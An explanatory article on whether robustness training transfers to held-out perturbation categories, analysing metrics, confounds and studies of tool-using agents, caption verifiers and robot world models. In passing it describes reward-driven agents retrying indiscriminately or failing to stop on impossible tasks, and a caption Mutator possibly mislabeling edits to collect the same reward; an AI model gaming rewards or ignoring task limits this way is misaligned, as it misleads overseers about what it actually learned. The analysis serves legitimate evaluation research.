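# Does robustness training carry over to kinds of perturbation left out of it? Held-out-category tests and how to read them

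## What holding out a perturbation category is meant to show

Robustness training prepares a machine-learning model for messier inputs than the ones it ordinarily learns from. Developers alter examples that the model should handle and train it to give the right answer anyway. Each alteration is a perturbation, a controlled change to a model's input, tools or environment that alters the difficulty of the task in a known way. Examples include a typo in a question, grain in a photograph, and an error message from software the model is using. Developers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use the model, so they hope that training on some perturbations will help with others. Researchers check this with a held-out-category test, in which they leave one kind of perturbation out of the training and then measure whether the model has improved on it.

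Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' emails into orders, complaints and cancellations, and the model does well on tidy emails but badly on untidy ones. The company trains it on emails full of typos and emails with odd synonyms, but not on emails dictated to a phone that misheard half the words. After training, the model sorts dictated emails better than before. It may have learned something general, such as how to use the gist of a message, but the improvement has several other possible causes. The same uncertainty applies to published results. For example, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool-using agent (a language model that operates other software) closed about 27% of its gap on runtime errors after robustness training that included no runtime errors.

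### Four things a researcher can hold out

A perturbation type is one specific change, and a perturbation category is a group of types that share a mechanism. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) covers nine types in three categories. Its character-level category includes swapping two letters inside a word, its word-level category includes inserting a synonym, and its sentence-level category includes translating a sentence into another language and back. The training curriculum is the set of perturbations used in robustness training, along with their proportions and order.

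"Held out" can mean several things, some much more demanding than others. A common test set of distorted photographs, which Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe, has 15 types of distortion at five severities each, in four categories: pixel noise, blur, artificial weather and digital effects. Suppose that a model has trained on photographs with mild Gaussian noise, a fine random grain. A researcher could then test it on:

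- new items under the trained perturbation, meaning photographs it has not met, with the same mild grain;
- new severities, here a much heavier grain;
- a new type in a trained category, such as impulse noise, which scatters stray bright pixels over the picture;
- a whole category that training omitted, for example snow, frost and fog when the curriculum had no weather in it at all.

Only the last of these is a held-out category, which researchers leave out of robustness training and use only for testing. Results at one level do not guarantee the same results at the next. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares a split that holds out only the examples with a harder one that also holds out the tasks and prompt templates. It hypothesizes that one method's penalty for inconsistent answers does not carry over to the harder split. The conclusion can also depend on severity. *Transfer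 of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which studies small image changes that an attacker computes to fool a classifier, recommends testing a wide range of perturbation sizes before deciding whether robustness to one type carries over to another.

A single omitted category may also be unusually easy or hard. In leave-one-category-out training, researchers repeat the training once for each category, leaving that category out and then testing on it. Leave-one-type-out training does the same with individual types, but it is a weaker test because types similar to the omitted one stay in the curriculum.

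"Unseen" normally means unseen in robustness training. The same kind of perturbation may well have appeared in pretraining, the earlier and far larger round of training on text or images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale image collections already contain blur and compression marks, so a good score on such distortions may reflect earlier exposure. The same problem affects language models, which have sometimes seen test material word for word. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable automatic graders, cites a check in which a Qwen model, given 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a well-known mathematics test, reconstructed 54.6% of the set, against 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Such exposure does not invalidate a comparison of a model before and after robustness training, since its pretraining is the same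 in both cases. But it leaves open whether robustness training taught a new ability or only drew out an existing one.

### Three formulas

Write A_clean for a model's accuracy on clean inputs and A_c for its accuracy on inputs with perturbations from category c. The robustness gap, for one model and one category, is

gap = A_clean − A_c

An improvement needs something to improve on. The reference model is the model against which researchers measure it, such as the untrained base model or one that trained on clean data only. Gap closure is the fraction by which the trained model's gap is smaller than the reference model's:

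gap closure = 1 − gap(trained) / gap(reference)

Both quantities depend on clean accuracy, so they can be badly misleading. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes of training the email sorter.

| Model | A_clean | A_c (dictated emails) | Gap | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Trained, outcome A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Trained, outcome B | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −17% |

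In outcome A the gap closes by a third (1 − 0.20/0.30), but only because the model sorts tidy emails worse than before. It sorts dictated emails exactly as well as it did. In outcome B the model sorts both kinds better but the gap widens, so a company that chose by gap closure would pick A, the worse sorter.

Losses of clean accuracy do occur in practice, but they are usually smaller. Liu and colleagues found that, compared with training on unperturbed data, training on perturbed data usually cut relative degradation (the gap divided by clean accuracy) by around 4% to 6% and usually lowered performance on clean problems by 1% to 3%. Dividing by clean accuracy does not solve the problem, since relative degradation still drops from 43% to 33% in outcome A. The ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy has the same flaw. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial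 Training* (2020) gives the extreme case of a model that answers at random, which is perfectly robust by this ratio because it is equally bad on clean and perturbed inputs. One response is to build clean accuracy into the score, as *CHAOS* (2025), a test of chart-reading models, does. If two models have the same drop, its measure rates the one with lower clean accuracy as less robust.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead measure two quantities separately. Relative robustness is the change in accuracy on the harder test, which is zero in outcome A and 0.05 in outcome B. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on the harder test exceeds that of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. Training can raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, so they want a useful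 method to score above zero on both measures.

A small gap can also mean that the model makes little use of whatever the researcher perturbed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that the performance of robot-control models fell comparatively little when researchers altered their language instructions. The paper attributes this to the models relying on the instructions less than expected, and perhaps relying on the camera image instead.

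The third formula compares two training runs. Let s be the score on one category, for the base model, for a model whose curriculum included that category ("full"), and for a model whose curriculum left it out. Retained gain is the gain without the category divided by the gain with it:

retained gain = (s_left-out − s_base) / (s_full − s_base)

If the base sorter gets 0.40 of dictated emails right, the fully trained one 0.60 and the one trained without dictated emails 0.46, the retained gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. This is more informative than gap closure because it compares the held-out gain with the gain from direct training. It becomes unstable when direct training hardly helps, since the denominator is then close to zero. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, defined a similar measure for pairs of image distortions. They divide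 the robustness gained on one distortion by training on another by the robustness gained by training on it directly, average the two directions, and set negative results to zero. Setting negative results to zero suits their purpose of finding redundant distortions, but it hides any harm that training on one distortion does to robustness on the other.

### What the omission rules out, and what it leaves open

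Direct supervision means improving on a category by training on examples of it. Leaving the category out removes this cause of improvement. If the robustness training included no dictated emails, practice on dictated emails in that training cannot explain the sorter's gain. Zhou and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they interpret their result as "transfer rather than supervision".

Transfer is improvement on a held-out category *caused* by training on other categories, which is a much stronger claim than improvement alone. Establishing it requires knowing how well the sorter would have done on dictated emails after the same training without the typos and synonyms. A before-and-after comparison does not show this, and it leaves at least seven other explanations for the improvement.

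More or better training of any kind may have improved the model generally, whatever the perturbations contributed. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that better accuracy on ordinary photographs often explained what others had reported as robustness. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why, and Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, but the Qwen result shows that a gain after training is poor evidence that the content of the training produced it. Retained gain has the same problem. If another week of training on tidy emails would also have raised the sorter's score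 from 0.40 to 0.46, there was no transfer, even though the retained gain is still 30%.

A weak reference model makes almost any trained model look good. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the random-reward experiment. Most of these papers reported scores for the starting model well below those in official releases or standardized evaluations, and quite a few trained models did worse than the starting model did when it was measured properly. A drop in clean accuracy, as in outcome A, can also shrink the gap without any gain on the held-out category.

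Response bias is a general shift towards one kind of answer, which raises scores wherever that answer is right. If training makes the sorter more likely to answer "complaint", and customers mostly dictate emails when they are angry, its score on dictated emails will rise even if it is no better at telling complaints from other emails.

Hidden similarity between categories means that training included something close to the held-out perturbation, but in a different category. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on altered photographs without motion blur, then tested them on photographs with it. Classifiers trained on geometric changes such as shifts did much better than one trained on unaltered photographs, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each photograph. Overlaid shifted copies look like blur, so the classifiers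 trained on them had already seen something similar to the test distortion, even though motion blur itself was excluded.

Selection on the test category is harder for outsiders to notice. Researchers may use held-out scores to choose a training recipe or a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), and the category then affects the result without being in the training data. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026), a study of models that check captions against images, guards against this by keeping the labels of its outside tests out of training, validation and checkpoint selection.

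Finally, a gain on a held-out category may be due to chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on tests of 30 or 40 problems, where one extra correct answer adds about three points. A held-out gain of five points on a test that size is therefore very little evidence that robustness has carried over.

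### Transfer and overfitting in the same model

Curriculum-specific overfitting is improvement confined to the trained perturbations, or to surface features of how they were generated. A sorter might learn the patterns of one typo-generating program and still fail on typos that people make. Zhou and colleagues describe a gain on their omitted category as evidence of "behavioral transfer rather than curriculum-specific overfitting". The "rather than" goes too far, because both can occur together. A model may gain 30 points on trained categories and 5 on a held-out one. If none of the rival explanations accounts for the 5 points, they are transfer, but the other 25 did not carry over. A held-out gain therefore refutes only the claim that *all* of the improvement was overfitting.

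In image classification, robustness sometimes carries over only partly to unfamiliar distortions. Mintun and colleagues tested existing robustness methods on distortions they had chosen to be unlike the usual ones. The methods performed markedly worse than on the usual set, but some still beat ordinary training.

Training on one category of perturbation can also make a classifier less robust to another, which is called negative transfer. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* reports that robustness to one type of attack sometimes hurts robustness to others. Laugros and colleagues took four classifiers that do better than a standard one on a popular set of distortions and tested them on two distortions outside that set, a blank border around the picture and a blank square inside it. Three of the four did worse than the standard classifier on both. An average score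 near zero on a held-out category may therefore hide a gain on one type and an equal loss on another.

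## Tool-using agents tested on runtime errors they were not trained on

When a customer asks a tool-using agent for a bank balance, the language model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name (QueryBalance) and the values to send it (the customer's access token). A program runs the call and passes the result back to the model. Sometimes the tool times out or refuses the request for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. Zhou and colleagues trained an agent on garbled requests and confusing lists of tools, but not on failures of this kind. It coped better with these failures than a similar agent trained on clean examples, and they interpret the difference as transfer. Their published figures support this interpretation much less strongly than the headline result suggests.

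### The tasks and the four categories

Their test set, AgentRobustBench, starts with 199 tasks from five existing collections of tool-use problems. Each task has a known correct answer, which always involves calling a tool. For example, one task asks for the capital of Brazil and offers tools that look up a country's capital, largest city and population. The researchers applied each of 22 perturbation types to the tasks it fitted, producing 3,522 perturbed items. They traced each type to a bug report from working agent software or to a published study, though they acknowledge that the match is loose for four types.

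The categories take their names from the parts of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on incomplete information:

- Observation perturbations (four types) change the text that the model reads. One adds typos to the request ("Find teh type of gene mutaiton"), and the others reword the request or the documentation of the tools.
- Action perturbations (six types) change the list of tools. Five of them add a second tool with the same name as the correct one but with missing or wrong documentation. The sixth adds tools that do something similar to the correct one.
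- Reward perturbations (six types) change the information that helps a model choose between similar tools. For example, the user asks for a cheap option, and a tool with "Budget" in its name has a description that lists a higher cost. Despite the category's name, these perturbations do not touch the reward that the model receives in training.
- Transition perturbations (six types) make the first tool call fail, with a timeout, a rate limit, an authentication error, a server error, a malformed response, or a response in the wrong format.

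Transition errors are the held-out category. The other three categories are edits to text, which researchers can write into training examples in advance. A transition error can occur only after the model has made a call, and the training setup had no step for returning such an error, so the researchers had a practical as well as a scientific reason to leave the category out. They had hypothesized that training on the other three would not help with transition errors, and they call the improvement their most surprising finding.

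### How the test scores a response to an error

In a transition trial, the model receives an unperturbed task and makes its first call. The test program intercepts the call and returns a fixed error message instead of a result. The scorer grades only the model's second turn, giving full credit for the correct call and none for a wrong call or a text reply. The test runs all 199 tasks with each of the six error messages, for a total of 1,194 trials.

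The correct call is the same before and after the error. An agent could therefore ignore the error message, repeat its first call, and score as well as it does on clean tasks. Its robustness gap would be zero even though it had not understood the error.

Repeating a call makes sense after a timeout, but less sense after some of the other errors. The rate-limit message means the provider has received too many requests in the past minute, so an immediate retry will probably fail too. The authentication message means the credentials are invalid or have expired, so resending them will normally fail. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked the customer for the access token again after a timeout and scored zero. The same reply would be sensible after an authentication error, but it would still score zero.

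Some stronger models do badly on these errors. OpenAI's o4-mini made the correct call after 62% of timeouts and 67% of malformed responses, but after only 7% of rate-limit errors and just under 10% of authentication errors. It may have held off because an immediate retry was pointless. This is a guess, since the paper does not classify o4-mini's replies, but a low transition score does not clearly show that an agent is fragile.

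### Training without runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with three billion parameters, using a public recipe called ToolRL. The recipe uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt (four here) and training favours those that score above the group's average. An answer can earn one point for its format and three for naming the right tool with the right values.

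To train ToolRL-DR-Full, the researchers replaced the original recipe's 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 observation, action and reward types. "DR" stands for domain randomization, a technique from robotics in which developers vary the training environment widely so that the robot is less likely to meet unfamiliar conditions in real use. They trained a second model, ToolRL-DR-Mixed, on roughly equal numbers of clean and perturbed examples. They compared both with ToolRL-Clean, which the recipe's original developers had trained on clean examples and released.

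DR-Full and DR-Mixed each come from a single training run of about nine hours. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps and chose among them using 79 validation examples from the training corpus. These examples contained the trained perturbations but no transition errors, and no task appears in both training and testing, so there is little reason to suspect that the gain came from selecting checkpoints on the test category. The single runs are a bigger worry, because the paper's confidence intervals account for the limited number of test items but not for how much the scores would change if someone trained the same model again.

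### The 27% figure and the choice of reference model

Runtime errors are a serious problem for nearly all of the 21 models in the study. They lowered accuracy by about 30 points on average, and larger models did not reliably do better. DR-Full looks like an advance, with a transition gap of 0.231, about 27% smaller than ToolRL-Clean's 0.315. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent trying again after failures where it would previously have given up.

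The table below also includes the base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before any of this training. The accuracies and gaps come from the paper and its public leaderboard, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Transition accuracy | Transition gap | Gap as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.608 | 0.371 | 0.237 | 39% |
| ToolRL-Clean | 0.638 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 49% |
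| DR-Full | 0.643 | 0.412 | 0.231 | 36% |
| DR-Mixed | 0.658 | 0.426 | 0.232 | 35% |

The base model's gap was 0.237, so DR-Full's gap of 0.231 is only about 2.5% smaller (1 − 0.231/0.237). The 27% gap closure is measured against the model trained on clean examples, whose gap was wider than the base model's.

DR-Full looks slightly better when judged by accuracy. It beats ToolRL-Clean by 8.9 points on transition errors, where ToolRL-Clean is 4.8 points below the base model and DR-Full is 4.1 points above it. But DR-Full also gained 3.5 points on clean tasks, so most of its 4.1-point gain could reflect a general improvement at calling tools.

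The base model's gap may be small because a model with lower clean accuracy has less to lose. For this reason, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten recent models, divides each drop by the model's clean score. Doing the same here helps DR-Full, which loses 36% of its clean accuracy to transition errors while the base model loses 39%, but that difference is still far from the headline result of 27%.

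#### Did clean training do damage?

The same thing happened in the other two pairs of base and ToolRL models. Clean training lowered transition accuracy from 0.368 to 0.325 in a smaller Qwen model and from 0.343 to 0.332 in a Llama model, while it raised clean accuracy in both. The most extreme case is a version of the 3B model trained to imitate 4,000 clean examples, without reinforcement learning. Its clean accuracy was 0.598, close to the base model's, but its transition accuracy was about 0.02. A plausible reason is that none of this training rewards anything a model does after a failed call, so its ability to continue after one can decline.

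DR-Full may therefore do better because it avoids damage, though the scores for individual errors suggest that this explains only part of its advantage.

| Error | Base model | ToolRL-Clean | DR-Full | DR-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.543 | 0.477 | 0.548 | 0.558 |
| Rate limit | 0.191 | 0.070 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Authentication | 0.196 | 0.106 | 0.216 | 0.211 |
| Server error | 0.397 | 0.337 | 0.472 | 0.492 |
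| Malformed response | 0.543 | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Wrong response format | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.452 | 0.497 |

On timeouts and rate limits, DR-Full does no better than the untrained model, so it beats ToolRL-Clean there only by avoiding a loss relative to the untrained model. On server errors, malformed responses and wrong formats, it beats the untrained model by 5 to 9.5 points, so any evidence of a new ability is in those three categories.

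The right reference model depends on the question. For a developer who has already decided to use reinforcement learning and is only choosing training examples, the right comparison is between DR-Full and ToolRL-Clean. On that comparison, the perturbed examples seem well worth using. If the perturbations prevented damage from training, that counts as transfer even in the strict sense. But a claim that training made the agent *more persistent* needs a comparison with the agent before training, and there is little evidence for that comparison. The paper does not classify the base model's failures, so it can't show whether DR-Full gives up less often than the base model did.

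#### Was it the same training without the perturbations?

Even the comparison with ToolRL-Clean is imperfect, because Zhou and colleagues did not train that model themselves. They state that the models differ only in their training examples, and they followed the public code and settings, which helps. But the two teams may still have differed in hardware, software versions or choice of checkpoint, and reinforcement learning can give different results from one run to the next. The paper reports a highly significant difference in transition gaps (p < 0.001), but that test again accounts only for the choice of test items.

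Other models in the study show roughly how much transition accuracy can change without these perturbations. Five of them are Qwen3 models trained to use tools by other methods. Subtracting the leaderboard score of the matching Qwen3 model from each of theirs gives differences in transition accuracy ranging from a loss of 7.2 points to a gain of 8.9. Both extremes come from the same method, MUA-RL, applied to models of different sizes. MUA-RL trains agents in longer conversations with simulated users, which may have included some failed calls, so these differences do not measure chance alone. But they do show that a change as large as DR-Full's can come from training that used none of its perturbations.

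### More perturbation did not bring more transfer

If perturbed examples cause the improvement, we might expect a model that trains on more of them to improve more. Zhou and colleagues report such a dose response for observation and reward perturbations, placing DR-Mixed between ToolRL-Clean and DR-Full. Their results support this only for reward perturbations, where the gaps are 0.450 for ToolRL-Clean, 0.364 for DR-Mixed and 0.331 for DR-Full. On observation perturbations the gaps are 0.020, 0.049 and 0.009, so DR-Mixed has the largest. These differences are well within the margin of error, and the safest conclusion is that the observation results show no pattern.

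The held-out category shows no dose response either. DR-Mixed, with half the perturbed examples, has almost the same transition gap as DR-Full and slightly higher transition accuracy. Transfer is still possible, because half the perturbed examples might be enough to produce the full effect. But the simplest version of the damage explanation is less convincing, since DR-Mixed trained on about 2,000 clean examples and shows no sign of harm from them.

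The paper's design also cannot exclude an effect of the setup that DR-Full and DR-Mixed share. The same team trained both models with the same software and chose both checkpoints using the same perturbed validation set. If any of this raised transition accuracy, both models would improve by about the same amount, which is what happened. Retraining ToolRL-Clean in the same setup would test this and should take about nine more hours on the same two graphics cards. Until someone does so, the missing dose response is a reason for caution about the whole comparison.

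### Better recovery or more tool calls?

The main evidence for a more persistent retry policy is a count of failures. Zhou and colleagues divide these into wrong calls and omitted calls, in which the agent replied in words instead of calling a tool. Omitted calls fell from 47.0% of ToolRL-Clean's failures to 34.2% of DR-Full's, while wrong calls rose from 53.0% to 65.8%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the total number of failures also fell. The counts below, partly calculated from the published totals, show the results of the 1,194 trials more clearly.

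| Second turn after the error | ToolRL-Clean | DR-Full | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 | +106 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 | +34 |
| Omitted call | 380 | 240 | −140 |

DR-Full made 140 more calls than ToolRL-Clean and 106 more correct ones, raising the share of correct calls from 47% to 52%. At ToolRL-Clean's rate, the extra calls would have added only about 66 correct ones. So DR-Full was not simply making calls at random.

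But it could have done this without learning anything about errors, just by becoming more inclined to repeat its calls. When an agent gives up after a failure, its first call was often correct and only needs to be sent again. About 64% of DR-Full's calls on clean tasks are correct, so repeating calls more often would turn many omissions into successes and some into wrong calls, producing counts much like these.

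The training method makes such a shift quite likely. Perturbed inputs can keep an agent from calling a tool even when no tool has failed. In one of the paper's examples, a reworded tool description led ToolRL-Clean to conclude that no call was appropriate and reply in text. Training on inputs like this rewards the agent for calling a tool anyway, so it could learn to make a call whenever it is uncertain. This response bias would also raise its transition score, and AgentRobustBench cannot detect it because the benchmark has no task where the agent should refrain from calling a tool.

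The scoring adds to the doubt. The scores for individual errors imply that 46 of the 106 additional successes came after rate-limit and authentication errors, where retrying immediately is often wrong. The count of omitted calls also includes any output that the scoring program could not read as a tool call, so some of the fall in that count may be due to better formatting.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers tested persistence more directly by making the timeout recur, up to three times, when the agent retried. ToolRL-Clean's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. DR-Full should lose less accuracy if it really is more persistent, but the paper reports this test only for ToolRL-Clean.

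Extra calls can also use many tokens (the units of text a model processes), which a score based on success alone does not reflect. Xu and colleagues found that perturbations raised the average number of tokens per successful attempt by 73% for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. The median hardly changed, so a small number of very long attempts caused the increase. An agent that has learned to keep trying might well produce more of these long attempts.

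### A second test, with misleading metadata left out

Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that held out a different category, reward perturbations. They trained one model on observation and action perturbations, and another on those two plus reward perturbations. Both runs used 1,881 distinct examples, repeated to make 3,905, with the same settings and number of steps. Accuracy on reward perturbations was 18.8% for ToolRL-Clean, 23.0% for the model trained without them, and 30.3% for the model trained with them.

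Training without the held-out category therefore retained about 37% of the gain (calculated as 4.2 out of 11.5 points). Measuring from the untrained base model, at 16.2%, would raise the figure to 48%, but 37% is the better estimate because the higher figure credits the perturbations with an improvement that clean training also produced.

Unlike the test on transition errors, this experiment also measured the effect of training directly on the held-out category. The same team trained both new models under the same conditions, so the 7.3-point difference between them is a fairly trustworthy measure of that effect. The 4.2-point gain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8) is less certain because it again depends on a comparison with the public ToolRL-Clean model, and each condition had only one run.

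The omitted category is also quite similar to one that was kept in training. Action perturbations place a second AddAgenda tool beside the correct one, and reward perturbations place an AddAgenda_1 beside it. In both cases the agent has to read the documentation rather than rely on the name. This similarity could account for much of the 4.2-point gain, and a gain between such similar categories is weak evidence that training on text edits prepares an agent for runtime failures.

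Neither new model was trained on transition errors, so their transition scores would have provided two more checks on the original result. The paper reports only their reward scores. Its evidence on robustness training comes from four runs, each on a different set of examples.

### Episodes where retrying is the wrong response

To find out whether DR-Full recovers better or merely makes more calls, researchers would need tasks on which another call is a mistake. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) included some in a study of agents facing changes left out of their training. In one test, a tool returns an error and the agent has to switch to another tool that does the same job. The study scores adaptability as e^−(n−1), where n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool. An agent scores 1 if it switches after one failure and 0.37 if it tries the broken tool a second time, though that second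 attempt would get full credit on AgentRobustBench.

Lv and colleagues also set tasks that no available tool could solve and measured how often the agent recognized this. They report that agents trained with reinforcement learning showed "boundary blindness", a failure to recognize when a task is impossible, and they attribute it to a reward that favours reaching the goal. ToolRL's reward likewise gives no credit for stopping. DR-Full could easily have the same problem, but their study did not test for it.

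The Amazon design in *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what is needed. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an agent that retries indiscriminately will look robust if a failure happens to disappear on the next call, so they fix in advance what each episode requires. In some episodes the original tool remains usable, so retrying can work. In others they block that tool throughout, and the agent must find an equivalent one. In the rest they block every route to a solution, and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person. They also add random failures, including all six errors in AgentRobustBench and three silent ones, such as out-of-date data.

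Applied to DR-Full and the base model, this design would give the two explanations different predictions:

| Episode | Right response | If DR-Full recovers better | If DR-Full only calls more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying works | Repeat the call | More successes | More successes |
| The tool is blocked | Switch to another tool | More successes | More repeated calls, few extra successes |
| Every route is blocked | Stop and report the problem | Stops at least as often as before | Stops less often |

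AgentRobustBench covers only the first row, where the predictions are the same.

Chen and colleagues supply the design but do not answer the question. They trained their agents on all three kinds of episode but did not score the episodes in which stopping is right. The benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping, and they chose not to add a reward for it in case agents learned to give up too early. They acknowledge that they have not shown that their agents learned when to stop, and warn that training for persistence could encourage excessive retrying against real services.

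The available measurements suggest that recovery skills carry over only weakly to new settings. The main agent, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was trained on retail customer service. Training raised its success rate on new retail tasks with failing tools from 20.1% to 26.4%. The untrained model reached 36.9% when given written guidance on recovery and running estimates of which failures it could recover from. Without such guidance, the trained agent gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on BFCL, a general test of tool calling, and its results on telecom tasks were within the noise.

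These tests used new subject matter but the same kinds of failure that the agent had trained on, so they measure transfer between domains rather than to a held-out category. The gains are also small enough that they might not replicate. Each model had only one training run, and a gain of 1.5 points on BFCL's 200 tasks is three more tasks solved.

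## Leaving out one type at a time in image-caption checking and robotics

In the tool-agent experiment, training that left out misleading metadata retained about 37% of the gain from direct training, but the experiment measured that gain from a model another team trained. Huang and colleagues, who study models that check captions against images, avoid this problem by training every version themselves, from the same starting model and with the same training budget. They also repeated the test for three kinds of error.

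### How the caption checker trains

The training method, called PROVE, uses 48,000 images with captions that are nearly all correct, and one small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B, which plays three roles depending on its prompt. Each training episode has four steps:

1. Perturb: as the Mutator, the model changes one detail of the caption, for example "four divers" to "five divers", and labels the change as an object, attribute, count or relation edit.
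2. Verify: as the Verifier, it judges whether the altered caption fits the image and gives a reason.
3. Repair: as the Repairer, it uses that reason to correct the caption.
4. Verify again: as the Verifier, it judges the repaired caption.

The Mutator earns a reward when the Verifier misses its change or rejects the repair. The Repairer earns one when the Verifier accepts the repair and when the verdict changes between the two checks. The Verifier earns no reward, but all three roles share the same parameters, so training the other two also changes how the model verifies. Testing uses only the Verifier. Training with all four edit types raised its average score on four collections of caption tests from 83.2 to 86.9.

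### About half the gain without the omitted type

For the leave-one-type-out test, Huang and colleagues removed one edit type from the Mutator's options. They resampled the other three to keep the number of episodes and the optimisation budget the same, then tested the model on captions of the missing type.

| Edit type left out | Base model | Trained without it | Trained with all four | Retained gain |
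|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.1 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 52.4% |
| Attribute | 78.1 | 81.1 | 84.1 | 50.0% |
| Relation | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 48.2% |

The paper reports no result for count edits.

A before-and-after comparison alone would show only that the model trained without attribute edits gained 3.0 points on attributes. The fully trained model gained 6.0 points, so half of that gain depends on training with attribute edits.

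If removing attribute edits had also made training a quarter shorter, the model might have missed the last 3.0 points simply because it trained less. Resampling the remaining types avoids this by keeping the training budget the same. But if the four types were equally common to begin with, each remaining type now appears a third more often, and this extra training could raise the score on the omitted type.

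We also can't tell from this comparison how much of the retained half of the gain is transfer, since the perturbations may not have caused all of it. The three fractions are very similar, as we would expect if about half of the gain came from something common to all the runs, such as practice at comparing long captions with images. Training a model for the same length of time on unaltered captions would test this, but the paper includes no such run.

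A general improvement is less likely, because average scores across three full training runs fell by 0.4 points on MMMU and 0.9 on MathVista, two broader tests of reasoning about images, and by 2.0 on ViVerBench, another test of visual verification. Any benefit common to all the runs was probably quite specific to captions.

The decimals in the table also overstate the precision of the results. The paper reports no repeat runs for the leave-one-out models, and its three full runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 points on the overall average. If the model trained without object edits had scored 0.3 points higher or lower, its retained gain would have been 67% or 38%. The same change would move the relation result only to 54% or 43%, because the full gain there is larger.

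### Test categories that overlap with the remaining edits

The test captions come from existing benchmarks, so a model cannot score well just by learning the quirks of the Mutator's edits. But the benchmarks do not match the edit types exactly. All three rows of the table can be reproduced by averaging the paper's separate benchmark scores. The attribute score averages the attribute sections of ARO and VL-CheckList, and the relation score averages their relation sections. The object score averages VL-CheckList's object section with the whole of FG-OVD, a benchmark of fine-grained recognition. Recognising objects at that level of detail may well depend on attributes such as colour, in which case the attribute edits that stayed in training gave direct practice for part of the object test.

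The Mutator may also have kept making the removed edits under a different label. The program that applies each edit checks that its label is on the permitted list, but not that the label is accurate. In the paper's example of a relation edit, "standing indoors" becomes "standing outside", which could easily pass as an attribute of the person or the scene. After the researchers removed relation edits, the Mutator could have made the same change and labeled it an attribute edit. It would have received the same reward, since the reward depends on the Verifier's verdicts and the length of the edit. Checking the edits themselves would show how often this happened.

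Both kinds of overlap would raise the retained gain, as would a benefit shared by all the runs. The retained half is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on transfer between edit types than as an estimate.

### A robot world model that predicts success too often

A robot world model predicts what will happen if a robot makes a given series of movements, so developers can compare plans without running them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found that released models often predict success for movements that fail. Their measure, value optimism, is the share of failing movement sequences that a model gives a value above 0.5, where a higher value means a better expected outcome. One model, Cosmos Policy, had a value optimism of 79% on 484 failures in LIBERO-Goal, part of a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks.

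Their remedy, CureWM, starts from successful demonstrations and alters the robot's movements partway through, for example by weakening its grip or tilting its wrist. The researchers run each altered version in the simulator to see whether it still succeeds, then continue the model's training on its original data plus 242 of these failures and 580 successes. Value optimism fell to 30% in the main run and averaged 38% over four runs. A comparison model trained for just as long on only the original data stayed at about 80%, so longer training does not explain the fall. The caption study has no such comparison.

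The researchers tested transfer by leaving out one failure type at a time, for five of the six types. Each time, they removed every altered replay of that type, kept everything else, and trained two models independently. They then measured how often each model was optimistic about failures of the missing type in two groups, A and B. The table gives the results as numbers of failures, calculated from the paper's percentages.

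| Type left out | Group A: failures | Group A: released model | Group A: two new models | Group B: failures | Group B: released model | Group B: two new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry slip | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Contact oscillation | 13 | 12 | 7 and 9 | 19 | 11 | 11 and 11 |
| Insufficient grip | 31 | 25 | 14 and 6 | 25 | 15 | 6 and 10 |
| Premature release | 36 | 32 | 15 and 20 | 31 | 16 | 7 and 7 |
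| Wrist tilt | 24 | 20 | 18 and 18 | 33 | 19 | 23 and 23 |

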